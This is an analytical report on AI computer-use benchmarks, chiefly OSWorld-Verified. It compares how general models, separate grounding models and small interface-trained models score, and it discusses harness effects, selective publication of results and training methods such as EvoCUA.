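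Gemini 3.6 Flash's 10.4-point lead over Luna is more than three standard errors, although Luna led by four points on SWE-bench Pro and by 163 rating points on GDPval-AA. Google may have put more effort into interface training or tested Luna in a harness that didn't suit it. The table alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but Moonshot's experience with GPT-5.2 is a reason to take the harness explanation seriously.

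Gemini 3.6 Flash's exact general index is harder to establish. In a post about an Artificial Analysis chart, Willison lists it among the models above DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 50. Its general level was therefore at least close to that of Luna and Muse Spark 1.1, while its computer-use score was almost as high as those of the best Claude models.

In February, Gemini 3 Pro tied for first on the general index but scored very low at computer use. In July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash outscored Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at computer use, yet in September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI in general capability. Even if Moonshot's test badly understated Gemini 3 Pro's ability, a company's relative strength at computer use doesn't seem to be fixed.

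Qwen3.8-Max has the highest score of any single model here, 86.1%, but Alibaba measured it itself, and Yutori's early August copy of the official board has no entry for the model. Its general results are strong but not the best. It scored 67.7% on the version of SWE-bench Pro that Alibaba's Qwen team used, against 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, and its 43.6% on Humanity's Last Exam was the lowest of the three. Its computer-use score, which is level with Fable 5's, is therefore higher than one would expect from its coding and knowledge results, although it leads Opus 4.8's by less than one standard error.

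Outsiders can't use the open release to check the 86.1% because it accepts only text. Qwen published that version's weights (the model's trained numbers), but vision is available only through the hosted Qwen3.8-Max. These results don't include an exact index value for the Max version. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports the value for a much smaller model in the series, so the Max version probably scores higher than 52.

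### Whether the spread narrowed

The range of scores shrank from almost 58 points in Moonshot's table to about 13 points among the eight models in the summer table. Much of the original range came from unsuitable harnesses, though, so 19 points is a fairer starting figure for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Percentages also compress differences near the top of the scale, so it helps to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. Opus 4.5 had 1.97 successes per failure and GPT-5.2 had 0.90, a ratio of 2.2. By summer, Fable 5 had 6.1 and Luna had 2.6, a ratio of 2.3, so the gap in odds between the top and bottom of the table had not narrowed.

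But Luna is a low-priced model, whereas GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's leading one. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8, since both were among the strongest models their makers offered in June. Opus had only 1.4 times GPT-5.5's odds of success, even though Anthropic's revised harness helped its score. OpenAI therefore seems to have closed much of its earlier gap.

Repeating the February comparison with June's models gives similar results. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* reproduces Anthropic's figures for Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The February column uses OpenAI's 47.3% for GPT-5.2.

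| General measure | February correlation | June correlation | June without Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GDPval-AA | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All four correlations rose, partly because Fable 5 was first on everything. Without it, the other three models' order on GPQA Diamond is again the exact reverse of their order at computer use. All four models' GPQA scores are within 3.2 points, or about six questions, so the reversal is weak evidence about their general capability. The agreement between professional work and computer use is more informative because it holds without Fable 5, but three models would rank in the same order on both by chance one time in six.

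Models with similar scores on OSWorld-Verified may differ more on harder tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists that model at 47.9% on OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev's figures put the older Fable 5 at 66.1%. The two companies used their own settings, but this 18.2-point gap is much larger than the three-point gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified. Scores on the older benchmark may therefore have converged partly because models from several companies had learned to do short tasks.

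### Which scores developers publish

Companies have little reason to advertise poor results, so published scores are probably higher and closer together than a complete set would be. The official board does not solve this problem, because Xie and colleagues test a system when its developer arranges a run and agrees to disclose how the agent works, although trusted institutions can submit their own records. In Yutori's August copy of the board, the newest OpenAI models in the end-to-end category are computer-use-preview and o3, both tested in July 2025, and Google has no entry in that category.

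GPT-5.2 shows how a weak score can go unpublished for some time. Moonshot had found no public score when it wrote its report, nearly two months after the model's release. OpenAI published one only when the comparison made a newer model look impressive. The delay may have had an innocent cause, but a survey of published scores in January would have missed one of the clearest cases of a strong general model doing poorly at computer use.

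Grok 4.5 may be another missing case. It scored 54 on the general index, above Muse Spark 1.1, and had the highest SWE-bench Pro score in Google's comparison, but the table shows a dash for its OSWorld-Verified score. The dash could mean that the model does badly on that benchmark, that nobody had tested it, or that its maker cared more about coding.

Some high scores are published with too little information to judge them. Steel.dev lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 82.0% and its Flash version at 80.8%, but notes that the company doesn't state the step limit, the number of runs or the harness. Readers therefore can't tell whether Xiaomi tried several setups and reported the best result.

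Developers publish some unfavourable results. Google published a table in which Gemini 3.6 Flash trailed on coding and office work, and its page for Gemini 3.7 Flash shows another model ahead on OSWorld 2.0. Selective reporting is more likely to affect which benchmarks a company includes than to ensure that its model leads on all of them.

Suppose equally capable models had normally distributed computer-use scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and developers published only the scores above the average. The published scores would average about eight points too high, and their standard deviation would fall to about six. Computer-use ability would appear to have become more uniform even if the models had not changed.

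The effect on the correlation with general capability depends on which models are missing. Leaving out weak general models with weak computer-use scores would make the correlation look weaker than it is, because the only weak models left would be those unusually good at computer use. Leaving out strong general models with poor computer-use scores, as GPT-5.2 once was, would make it look stronger. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests for coding agents, cybersecurity and search, but its list of indices has none for computer use, so it can't fill these gaps.

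## General models given a separate component for clicking

OpenAI's o3 scored only 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, well below Claude models that were probably weaker overall. Researchers can investigate what o3 lacked by changing one part of a system. They either keep the general model and add a second model to do the clicking, or keep the rest of the system and change the general model. These tests come closer to isolating a cause than comparisons between different companies' finished products, because most of the system stays the same.

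### The planner and the grounding model

In a two-part system, a general model (the planner) chooses the next action, and a grounding model finds where on the screen to perform it. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, used GPT-4o as the planner and trained a grounding model called Jedi on 4 million examples. At each step, GPT-4o used the screen and the earlier actions to write a short instruction, such as to click a particular button. Jedi turned that instruction into an action at an exact position.

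The grounding model can be small because its task is narrow. Jedi-7B has 7 billion parameters. The smaller grounding model in *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), a system from Salesforce and two universities, is the same size and was trained with reinforcement learning on about 70,000 examples. It output a pair of coordinates and received a reward of 1 if the point fell inside the target and 0 if it didn't. Most earlier grounding models had learned to predict the exact centre of a target, although a click anywhere on a button works.

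The two jobs overlap, because finding a target can require knowledge of the program. Xie, Deng and colleagues built OSWorld-G, a test of 564 instructions paired with screenshots, and then rewrote the instructions so that they needed no such knowledge. For example, they replaced "Open the filter function for search settings" with a description of a funnel icon and its position. Jedi-7B's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.8% with the new wording. A planner that knows what the button looks like can therefore make the grounding model more accurate by describing it.

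### How click errors add up

If a task needs n clicks and each independently lands correctly with probability a, the chance that they all do is aⁿ.

| Accuracy per click | 5 clicks | 10 clicks | 20 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Raising click accuracy from 90% to 98% more than doubles the chance of making ten clicks in a row without a miss. A modest improvement in grounding can therefore greatly raise a benchmark score, even if the planner is no better.

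Real agents can also notice a missed click and try again. If an agent with 90% accuracy corrected half its misses, its effective accuracy would be 95%, and it would complete a sequence of ten clicks 60% of the time. But retries use up steps, and an agent that has mistaken one icon for another may well make the same mistake again.

Accuracy on grounding tests can't be used directly in this formula. GTA1's smaller grounding model found 67.7% of the targets on OSWorld-G with the rewritten instructions, which would imply a 2% chance of ten correct clicks in a row. Yet GTA1 completed more than half of the OSWorld tasks with o3 as its planner. OSWorld-G's targets are probably unusually hard, and Savarese and colleagues also told the planner to prefer keyboard shortcuts, which need no grounding.

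METR cited a finding that 75% of failures involved inaccurate clicks. That figure came from a sample of 550 failed attempts by agents using GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. Xie and colleagues found that the agents often described the right steps but then clicked in the wrong place.

Accurate clicking would have prevented fewer than 75% of the failures, though, because one attempt can contain several errors. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks alone and 27.0% with Jedi-7B as its grounding model, averaged over four runs. Xie, Deng and colleagues used no other special agent software, so this is a fairly clean test of grounding. Adding Jedi cut the failure rate from 95.0% to 73.0%, a reduction of 23%. A more accurate grounding model might have prevented more failures, but GPT-4o evidently had other weaknesses.

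### o3 with a grounding model

Three systems on the official leaderboard used o3 as the planner in July 2025, and each scored more than twice as high as o3 alone. The table gives results at 100 steps, with one attempt at each task.

| System | Score | Coding actions on the official board | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 23.0% | No | None |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 51.0% | No | None listed |
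| GTA1 with o3 | 53.1% | Yes | Eight candidate actions at each step; a command that fills spreadsheet cells |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 56.0% | No | Several grounding methods; a new plan after each subgoal |

The Jedi result is the best estimate of how much grounding added, because that system had the fewest other aids. Its gain of 28.0 points is about eight times the standard error. GTA1 scored two points higher than Jedi, and Agent S2.5 scored five points higher. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the extra aids in those systems may have added little.

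In GTA1, o3 proposes eight actions at each step and picks the best, but the system makes only one attempt at the task. On the original version of OSWorld, choosing among eight proposals raised the score from 43.4% to 45.2%. The spreadsheet command, which avoids a lot of clicking by letting the planner write values directly into cells, is harder to assess. GTA1 took its set of actions from Agent S2, so Agent S2.5 may have the same command even though the board lists it as having no coding actions.

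*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes another system that provides a rough check on how much code contributes. In it, o3 divides each task between a model that writes scripts and computer-use-preview, OpenAI's specialised model, which operates the screen. The full system scored 60.8%. Without the script-writing model it scored 50.7%, almost the same as o3 with Jedi. Code therefore added about 10 points in this system, much less than the 28 points that o3 gained from Jedi. The comparison with Jedi is loose, however, because computer-use-preview also plans its own steps within each subtask.

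Scores by type of task also suggest that o3 mainly lacked grounding. Song, Dai and colleagues break down the 100-step results as follows.

| Type of task | o3 alone | With Jedi-7B | GTA1 | Agent S2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 17.2% | 47.9% | 55.7% | 54.2% |
| Browser, email and video | 26.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 55.8% |
| Image and code editors | 38.8% | 75.9% | 61.2% | 75.4% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
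| Several applications | 16.5% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 44.1% |

Scores on office documents and on browser, email and video tasks more than doubled in all three systems. On operating-system tasks, o3 alone did as well as GTA1 and slightly better than the Jedi system. An agent can do many of these tasks by typing commands, so o3 could use its general ability without finding small targets. There are only 24 operating-system tasks, though, so the difference between 50.0% and 62.5% is three tasks.

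The effect of the step limit supports this explanation. With Jedi, o3 scored 42.4% in 15 steps, far more than it did alone in 100. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 added 5.8 points for o3 alone but only 0.4 with Jedi, according to Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The extra steps probably helped less with Jedi because o3 had fewer missed clicks to recover from.

These gains may be larger than a grounding model would produce on unfamiliar software. Xie, Deng and colleagues trained Jedi partly on screenshots from agents' earlier attempts at OSWorld tasks. Jedi's training therefore included programs and screen layouts that appear in the test, though the screenshots didn't train it to complete the tasks.

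### Different general models in the same system

If o3 mainly lacked grounding, a better general model should score higher once a grounding model does the clicking. Several groups have swapped the general model inside a system, and the table below gives their results. The differences in ECI are based on Epoch AI's values of 147 for o3, 150 for GPT-5 and 152 for Claude Opus 4.5. A dash means no comparable value is available.

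| System | Change of general model | ECI difference | Scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, 7B grounding model | o3 to GPT-5 | 3 | 53.1% to 61.0% | 7.9 |
| GTA1, 32B grounding model | o3 to GPT-5 | 3 | 55.4% to 63.4% | 8.0 |
| Agent S2.5 | o3 to GPT-5 | 3 | 56.0% to 58.4% | 2.4 |
| Agent S3 | o3 to GPT-5 | 3 | 61.1% to 62.6% | 1.5 |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 62.6% to 66.0% | 3.4 |
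| CoAct-1 | o4-mini to o3 | – | 43.4% to 60.8% | 17.3 |
| Pointer Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | – | 81.5% to 83.6% | 2.1 |

All seven gains are positive, but they vary a lot, even for the same pair of models. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points in GTA1 but only 1.5 in Agent S3. The gains in Agent S2.5, Agent S3 and Pointer Agent are each at most about one standard error if the errors are independent. The gains in GTA1 and CoAct-1 are statistically significant.

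GTA1's scores need the most care to interpret because its o3 and GPT-5 entries on the official board differ in both planner and grounding model. The o3 entry scored 53.1% with a 7-billion-parameter grounding model, and the GPT-5 entry scored 63.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Savarese and colleagues tested all four combinations, which separates the two effects behind the 10.3-point difference. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points with either grounding model, and using the larger grounding model added a little over two with either planner.

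The planner's prompt also changed. Savarese and colleagues told GPT-5 to start with a checklist and always use the direct command to edit spreadsheet values. The o3 prompt listed that command but didn't require it. Since office work is a large part of OSWorld, the new prompt might partly explain why GTA1 gained eight points while the other systems gained much less.

The gain also did not appear on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, where replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised GTA1's score by 1.3 points with the smaller grounding model and lowered it by 0.6 with the larger one. The standard error of each difference is nearly six points, so the true gain could still be several points. Even so, GTA1's result on OSWorld is probably at the high end of what a three-point ECI difference produces.

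Agent S3 provides a better series because its makers tested it with five general models. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports 33.3% with the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B, 49.8% with GPT-5 Mini, 61.1% with o3 and 62.6% with GPT-5. The board adds 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. The three models with known ECI values rank in the same order on both measures, though three are too few to prove much. Agent S3's score rose 4.9 points from o3 to Opus 4.5, a difference of five ECI points. Claude models acting alone improved at about the same rate, gaining 4.9 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, a difference of four ECI points.

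The 3.4-point gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is the difference between the averages of ten GPT-5 runs and five Opus runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Opus was probably better on these tasks, but it is less certain that it would win on a different sample. The two sets of runs were two months apart, and the board doesn't record whether Simular, which makes Agent S3, changed any of its code in between.

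Changes to the software can easily produce larger gains than these. Keeping GPT-5 as the general model, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues raised Agent S2's score from 48.8% to 57.9% by removing a separate layer that divided each task into subgoals, then to 62.6% by adding an agent that writes code. The resulting system, Agent S3, scored 6.6 points higher with GPT-5 than Agent S2.5 did with o3, but o3 scored 61.1% in Agent S3, so only 1.5 of those points came from the change of model.

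CoAct-1 has the largest gain and a relatively clean design. Song, Dai and colleagues replaced the planner, o4-mini, with o3 and kept the clicking and script-writing models fixed. The score rose 17.3 points, far more than GTA1 gained from a larger grounding model, so the quality of the planner made a big difference once another model handled the clicking.

The two Pointer Agent entries have the same date, so the system probably didn't change between them. But they are weaker evidence about grounding, because the official board doesn't show which model did the clicking. It has a column for coding actions but none for separate grounding models. Both scores are also close to the benchmark's ceiling of about 90%.

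### How much general ability was hidden

Adding a grounding model and changing the planner both raised scores, but neither result alone shows that poor clicking had hidden o3's general ability. A simple calculation shows how it could have. Suppose each task requires a correct plan and ten correct clicks, and that one planner finds a correct plan for 60% of tasks while a better planner does so for 75%. With 90% accuracy per click, they would score 21% and 26%. With 98% accuracy, they would score 49% and 61%, so better clicking would widen the gap between the same two planners from 5 points to 12.

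The gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 fits this idea. Opus scored 66.3% alone, 43 points more than o3, but led by only 4.9 points inside Agent S3. The two models differ by five points on ECI, so the smaller gap is much closer to what one would expect from general capability. Most of the larger gap probably reflected interface skill.

Agent S3's performance still depended heavily on the general model used as its planner. It scored only 33.3% with Qwen3-VL-30B and 49.8% with GPT-5 Mini. These results count against the alternative explanation that Agent S3 contributes so much that the choice of general model hardly matters. Agent S3 brought o3 close to Opus because o3 was already a strong planner.

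OpenAI also improved o3 by training it to use interfaces, without adding a second model. This Operator version of o3 scored 42.9% on the original OSWorld with up to 200 steps. Savarese and colleagues got 45.2% in 100 steps by pairing ordinary o3 with GTA1, a separate model trained to click. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the two methods worked about equally well.

However, weak clicking had only partly hidden the difference in general capability. Without any grounding model, o3 scored 23.0% and GPT-4o about 5%, a gap of 18 points, compared with 24 points when both used Jedi. In the simple model above, better clicking would not change the ratio between the two scores, but the ratio fell from 4.6 to 1.9. That model evidently leaves something out, perhaps that o3 was also better than GPT-4o at clicking, or better at finding ways to avoid clicking.

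Grounding with Jedi helped o3 more than GPT-4o, turning 36% of o3's failures into successes compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. We would expect this if o3 more often had the right plan and only clicked in the wrong place. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4o results come from the original OSWorld and the o3 results from the 2025 revision. GTA1 with o3 scored eight points higher on the revised version, so some of o3's apparent advantage could come from the repaired tasks.

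### Whether current models still gain

A separate grounding model probably now adds little to the best general models on short tasks. Simular says Agent S2 paired general planners with specialised grounding models, and Agent S3 appears to have kept that arrangement. Agent S3 had added 38 points to o3's score, but Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% over five runs with it and scored 66.3% alone. UiPath's framework also left Opus's score almost unchanged, and the two frameworks that raised it by eight to ten points both used coding actions.

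OpenAI's models took longer to reach this point. GPT-5.2 alone scored 47.3%, almost 14 points below the older and less capable GPT-5 in GTA1 with the 7-billion-parameter grounding model. GPT-5.4 alone scored 75.0%, higher than any single-attempt GPT-5 system on the official board. OpenAI had apparently built into the general model much of what outside researchers had been adding.

More recent results with Claude models suggest that a separate clicking component adds a modest gain at most. Pointer Agent scores 9.4 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's official result, but only 3.0 points, or about one standard error, above the 78.5% that Steel.dev lists for Sonnet on Anthropic's revised harness. Coding actions may explain some of that 3.0-point lead. Claude Fable 5 later scored 86.0% without a framework or coding actions, higher than Pointer Agent with either Claude model.

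No pair of 2026 runs on the official board differs only in whether a separate model does the clicking. To measure the remaining gain directly, researchers would need to run a current model twice in the same harness, once giving its own coordinates and once passing its instructions to a grounding model.

Extra software can still help on longer tasks, but perhaps for a different reason. *StateAct* describes a system that gives Claude Opus 4.8 information directly from the programs it is using, so that it depends less on screenshots. On OSWorld 2.0, this raised Opus's strict score from 20.6% to 26.9% and its partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%, at about a ninth of the cost. The strict gain is only about seven tasks. A version that used only code, with no agent to operate the screen, scored 45.9% on the partial measure, lower than Opus working from screenshots alone. The system therefore still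 needed to operate the interface, but more of the full system's failures came from reasoning than from misreading the screen.

A good general model can also match a dedicated computer-use system on these longer tasks. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) gives partial scores of 77.3% for the company's Sai agent and 77.67% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1, an updated version of the benchmark. Sai cost an average of $14.34 per task, but Simular had no cost figure for Opus. Compared with the strongest general models, dedicated systems may now be more attractive for their price than for their accuracy.

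## Small models trained for interface tasks

Letting a 7-billion-parameter model do the clicking more than doubled o3's score, but o3 still did the planning. Other developers have trained small and medium-sized models to do both. Some of these models have matched or beaten much stronger general models on OSWorld-Verified, which would be surprising if general capability largely determined the scores.

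### Two Qwen models before and after training

Testing one model before and after interface training gives the cleanest evidence, because its size and original training stay the same. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two of Alibaba's openly released general models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, to operate computers. The resulting models are OpenCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B. XLANG Lab tested all four models, and the table gives their OSWorld-Verified scores at 100 steps.

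| Starting model | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9% | 34.8% | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | 40.0 |

Most of the training examples were recordings of annotators doing tasks on their own computers, made with a program that captured their screen, mouse and keyboard. Wang and colleagues then reduced thousands of tiny mouse movements to a short list of clicks, drags and typed text, and matched each action to the screen just before it. The public part of the collection has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

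The training mix also contained general text and images, so some of the gain could have come from general improvement. That share was probably small, because when Wang and colleagues left the general text out of the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, its computer-use score fell only slightly.

The original models often chose an acceptable next action, despite scoring only 4% or 5%. Wang and colleagues also compared single actions with lists of acceptable ones on 100 tasks held out of training. Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose an acceptable action 64.8% of the time and OpenCUA-32B 79.1%. Wrong actions compound as missed clicks do, so if one mistake ruined a task, these rates would give success on 1.3% and 9.6% of ten-step tasks. The test somewhat favours OpenCUA-32B because the test tasks came from the same collection as its training data.

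Better clicking explains only part of the improvement. On OSWorld-G, which tests finding targets in screenshots, the original Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5%, and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model with similar interface training, scored 45.7%. Yet the smaller model completed 23.1% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, about six times as many as the larger one. It had apparently learned to carry a task through many steps, including noticing and correcting mistakes. The original Qwen models thus lacked more skills than o3, whose main weakness was clicking.

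### How Meituan trained EvoCUA

Recordings of people are expensive, and they don't show a model how to recover from its own mistakes. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model mainly through practice. The team at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, started from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which scored 41.0% on OSWorld-Verified. The trained model, EvoCUA-32B, scored 56.7%.

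The first step is to make practice tasks. A general model that can read images receives some files, a role and a skill, such as a teacher editing lecture slides. It writes an instruction and a program that checks whether the finished work is correct. The program runs in a virtual machine, and any errors go back to the model until the program works. Another agent then attempts the task. Xue and colleagues compared the program's results with those of a separate scoring model and inspected disagreements by hand. This process produced tens of thousands of tasks.

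EvoCUA's training began with about 1,000 good examples, a stage that Xue and colleagues call the cold start. The model learned the format of its actions and useful habits, such as restating the goal at the start and checking the result before declaring a task finished.

The model then attempted tasks in virtual machines. The system gave more attempts to tasks that the model sometimes failed and fewer to those it completed reliably. Xue and colleagues kept the successful attempts, used another model to remove unnecessary steps, and trained EvoCUA on what remained. The reward was 1 if the checking program accepted the machine's final state and 0 otherwise.

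The next stage used failures. The system compared a failed attempt with a successful one and found the first step where the actions differed although the state of the machine was effectively the same. This gave a pair of responses, one better and one worse, for the same situation. Xue and colleagues trained on such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

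Here w is the better response and l is the worse one. π is the probability that the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it, and β sets the strength of the effect. If training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the expression in square brackets equals log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

Other pairs covered the moment just after a mistake. The better response was to stop, describe the unexpected screen and plan a way back, and the worse one was to carry on. Xue and colleagues then repeated the practice and preference stages. The table shows how much each change added to the score.

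| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| More complete set of mouse and keyboard actions | 4.84 |
| Cold start | 2.62 |
| Training on successful attempts | 3.13 |
| Preference training on mistakes | 3.21 |
| Another round of practice and preference training | 1.90 |
| Total | 15.70 |

The total gain is more than four standard errors, but most of the individual gains are smaller than one, so their order means little. Nearly a third of the total came from giving the model better controls, which is closer to repairing a harness than to teaching a skill. Some spreadsheet tasks were practically impossible without actions such as holding down Shift while clicking, which the new controls allowed.

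ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger model with more human help. Annotators spoke their thoughts aloud while they worked, so the training data included their reasons as well as their actions. Later they supervised the model in a virtual machine, accepting each action it proposed or replacing it with a better one. The resulting examples covered situations that the model's own actions had led to.

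ByteDance then trained UI-TARS-2 with reinforcement learning, using a reward based mainly on the final outcome. Many web tasks had no checking program, so a version of UI-TARS-2 judged the attempts from their text history and last five screenshots. It marked a fairly large number of failed attempts as successful, but training still worked. ByteDance explains that a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, which also deserve a reward. As training went on, the model wrote less reasoning before each interface action and needed fewer steps on general web tasks.

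These models can take little compute to run, but the research behind them took a lot. Xue and colleagues used more than a million hours of accelerator time over more than a thousand experiments, and Wang and colleagues trained OpenCUA-72B on 480 A100 chips. UI-TARS-2 is itself a large model, with 230 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time.

### Results against o3 and Claude

Two small models have attracted attention by finishing ahead of leading general models. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B finished ahead of o3 in July 2025, and Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French start-up H Company, did the same against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Holo3 has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which makes it fast and cheap to run.

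The table compares these results with general and coding scores. The OSWorld-Verified figures are all at 100 steps and come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard. H Company has not published a general index value for Holo3, so the table uses scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model Holo3 was built from.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | ECI | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.4% | – | – |
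| o3 | 23.0% | 147 | 69.1% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 144 (base model) | 69.2% (base model) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 153 | 79.6% |

The index values for the newer models come from Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* and *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. The coding scores come from the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* for o3, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* for the Qwen model, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matches flagship AI performance at one-fifth the cost* for Sonnet.

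UI-TARS-1.5-7B led o3 by 4.4 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors. Its lead was much clearer when agents had fewer steps, which means the small model worked more efficiently. It led by 10 points at 50 steps and by 15 points at 15 steps, where it scored 24.5% and o3 scored 9.1%.

The difference in general ability was very large. ByteDance lists no coding ability for UI-TARS-1.5, even at full size, whereas o3 resolved 69.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. By September 2025, another specialised model of the same size, DeepMiner-Mano-7B, had overtaken UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a score of 40.1%, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4's 41.4% at the same step limit.

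Holo3's result is more impressive because its score is high in absolute terms. It led Sonnet 4.6 by 8.3 points, or 2.6 standard errors, although its base model scored nine points lower than Sonnet 4.6 on ECI. Nine ECI points represent nearly eight months of progress at Epoch AI's long-run rate. Alibaba released the base model within about a week of Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.6, so release date doesn't explain the difference.

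The size of Holo3's lead depends on which scores are compared. The 80.4% is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while H Company's information page for the model, *Holo3 35B A3B*, gives 77.8%. Sonnet 4.6 later scored 78.5% on Anthropic's revised harness, so the two models seem about equal. Even a tie is strong evidence of specialisation, because Sonnet was ten points better than Holo3's base model at repairing software.

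In the table, Holo3's base model has almost the same coding score as o3 and a slightly lower ECI, but Holo3 scored 57 points higher than o3 on OSWorld-Verified. Even with Agent S3, o3 was 19 points behind. A buyer who knew only that a model had an ECI of about 145 could infer very little about its computer-use score.

General models have still usually held the top places. Among models without coding actions, the best specialised one on the official board in October 2025 was DeepMiner-Mano-72B at 53.9%, nine points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the specialised model Holo3 scored higher than the best general model on the board, Kimi K2.6 at 73.1%. By August, Claude Fable 5 was 5.6 points ahead of Holo3, which was the only specialised model among the ten highest entries in this category.

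### What happened to general abilities

Xue and colleagues tested whether interface training raises general scores along with computer-use scores. They used two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and OpenCUA-72B, the second of which had already had one course of interface training. The table gives each model's scores, in percent, before and after training with EvoCUA's method.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-VL-32B before | After | OpenCUA-72B before | After |
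|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University-level questions about images | 78.1 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Harder version of MMMU | 68.1 | 59.2 | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with diagrams | 85.9 | 80.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| MMStar | Questions that require looking at the image | 79.4 | 73.2 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 85.5 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding targets on professional software screens | 57.1 | 49.8 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

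The Qwen3-VL model became much better at computer use but worse at nearly everything else it was tested on. Its OSWorld-Verified score rose by almost 16 points, while its average on the five general benchmarks, which exclude ScreenSpot-Pro, fell by about six. An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. OpenCUA-72B's computer-use score rose by about 11 points, but its general average hardly changed.

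Xue and colleagues blame the losses on a mismatch in the training data. To preserve other abilities, they had mixed in general examples from their work on OpenCUA-72B. Those examples had no long reasoning, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking normally reasons at length before it answers. After training, the model's average output on the general tests fell from 3,620 tokens to 2,514. This explanation is plausible because OpenCUA-72B didn't suffer the same losses. If it is right, interface training with better-chosen examples should not damage general ability. Xue and colleagues plan to use such examples in later versions.

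Some of the starting scores came from other groups' reports, so differences in test settings may also explain part of the drop. All five general benchmarks involve images, so they don't measure the effect on coding or text-only reasoning.

EvoCUA-32B was much better at computer use than its base model, so it is surprising that it scored lower on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding small targets. It was also no better on OSWorld-G, where it scored 63.9% against the base model's 64.0%. Its gains must have come mainly from better controls and better handling of whole tasks, as with OpenCUA.

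There is also some evidence that skills transfer between interface work and other work. ByteDance trained one model to find information either through the screen alone or with terminals and other tools, and compared it with a model trained only on the screen. The first model did better even when both could use only the screen, despite having half as much screen training. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also describes substantial transfer from general reinforcement learning to agent tasks, but gives no figure.

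UI-TARS-2 did well on coding tests after its training. It scored 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on a test of command-line work, compared with 72.7% and 39.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Interface training evidently doesn't have to produce a narrow model. But ByteDance also trained UI-TARS-2 to use terminals and kept all of the base model's general training data, so the coding scores can't be attributed to practice with interfaces.

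### Help from stronger general models

These small models all started from capable general models and learned from examples, tasks or judgements that other models supplied, so they do not necessarily show that computer-use skill is independent of general capability.

| Model | General base | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for each step and flagged mistakes; o3 with Jedi supplied 8,000 recordings |
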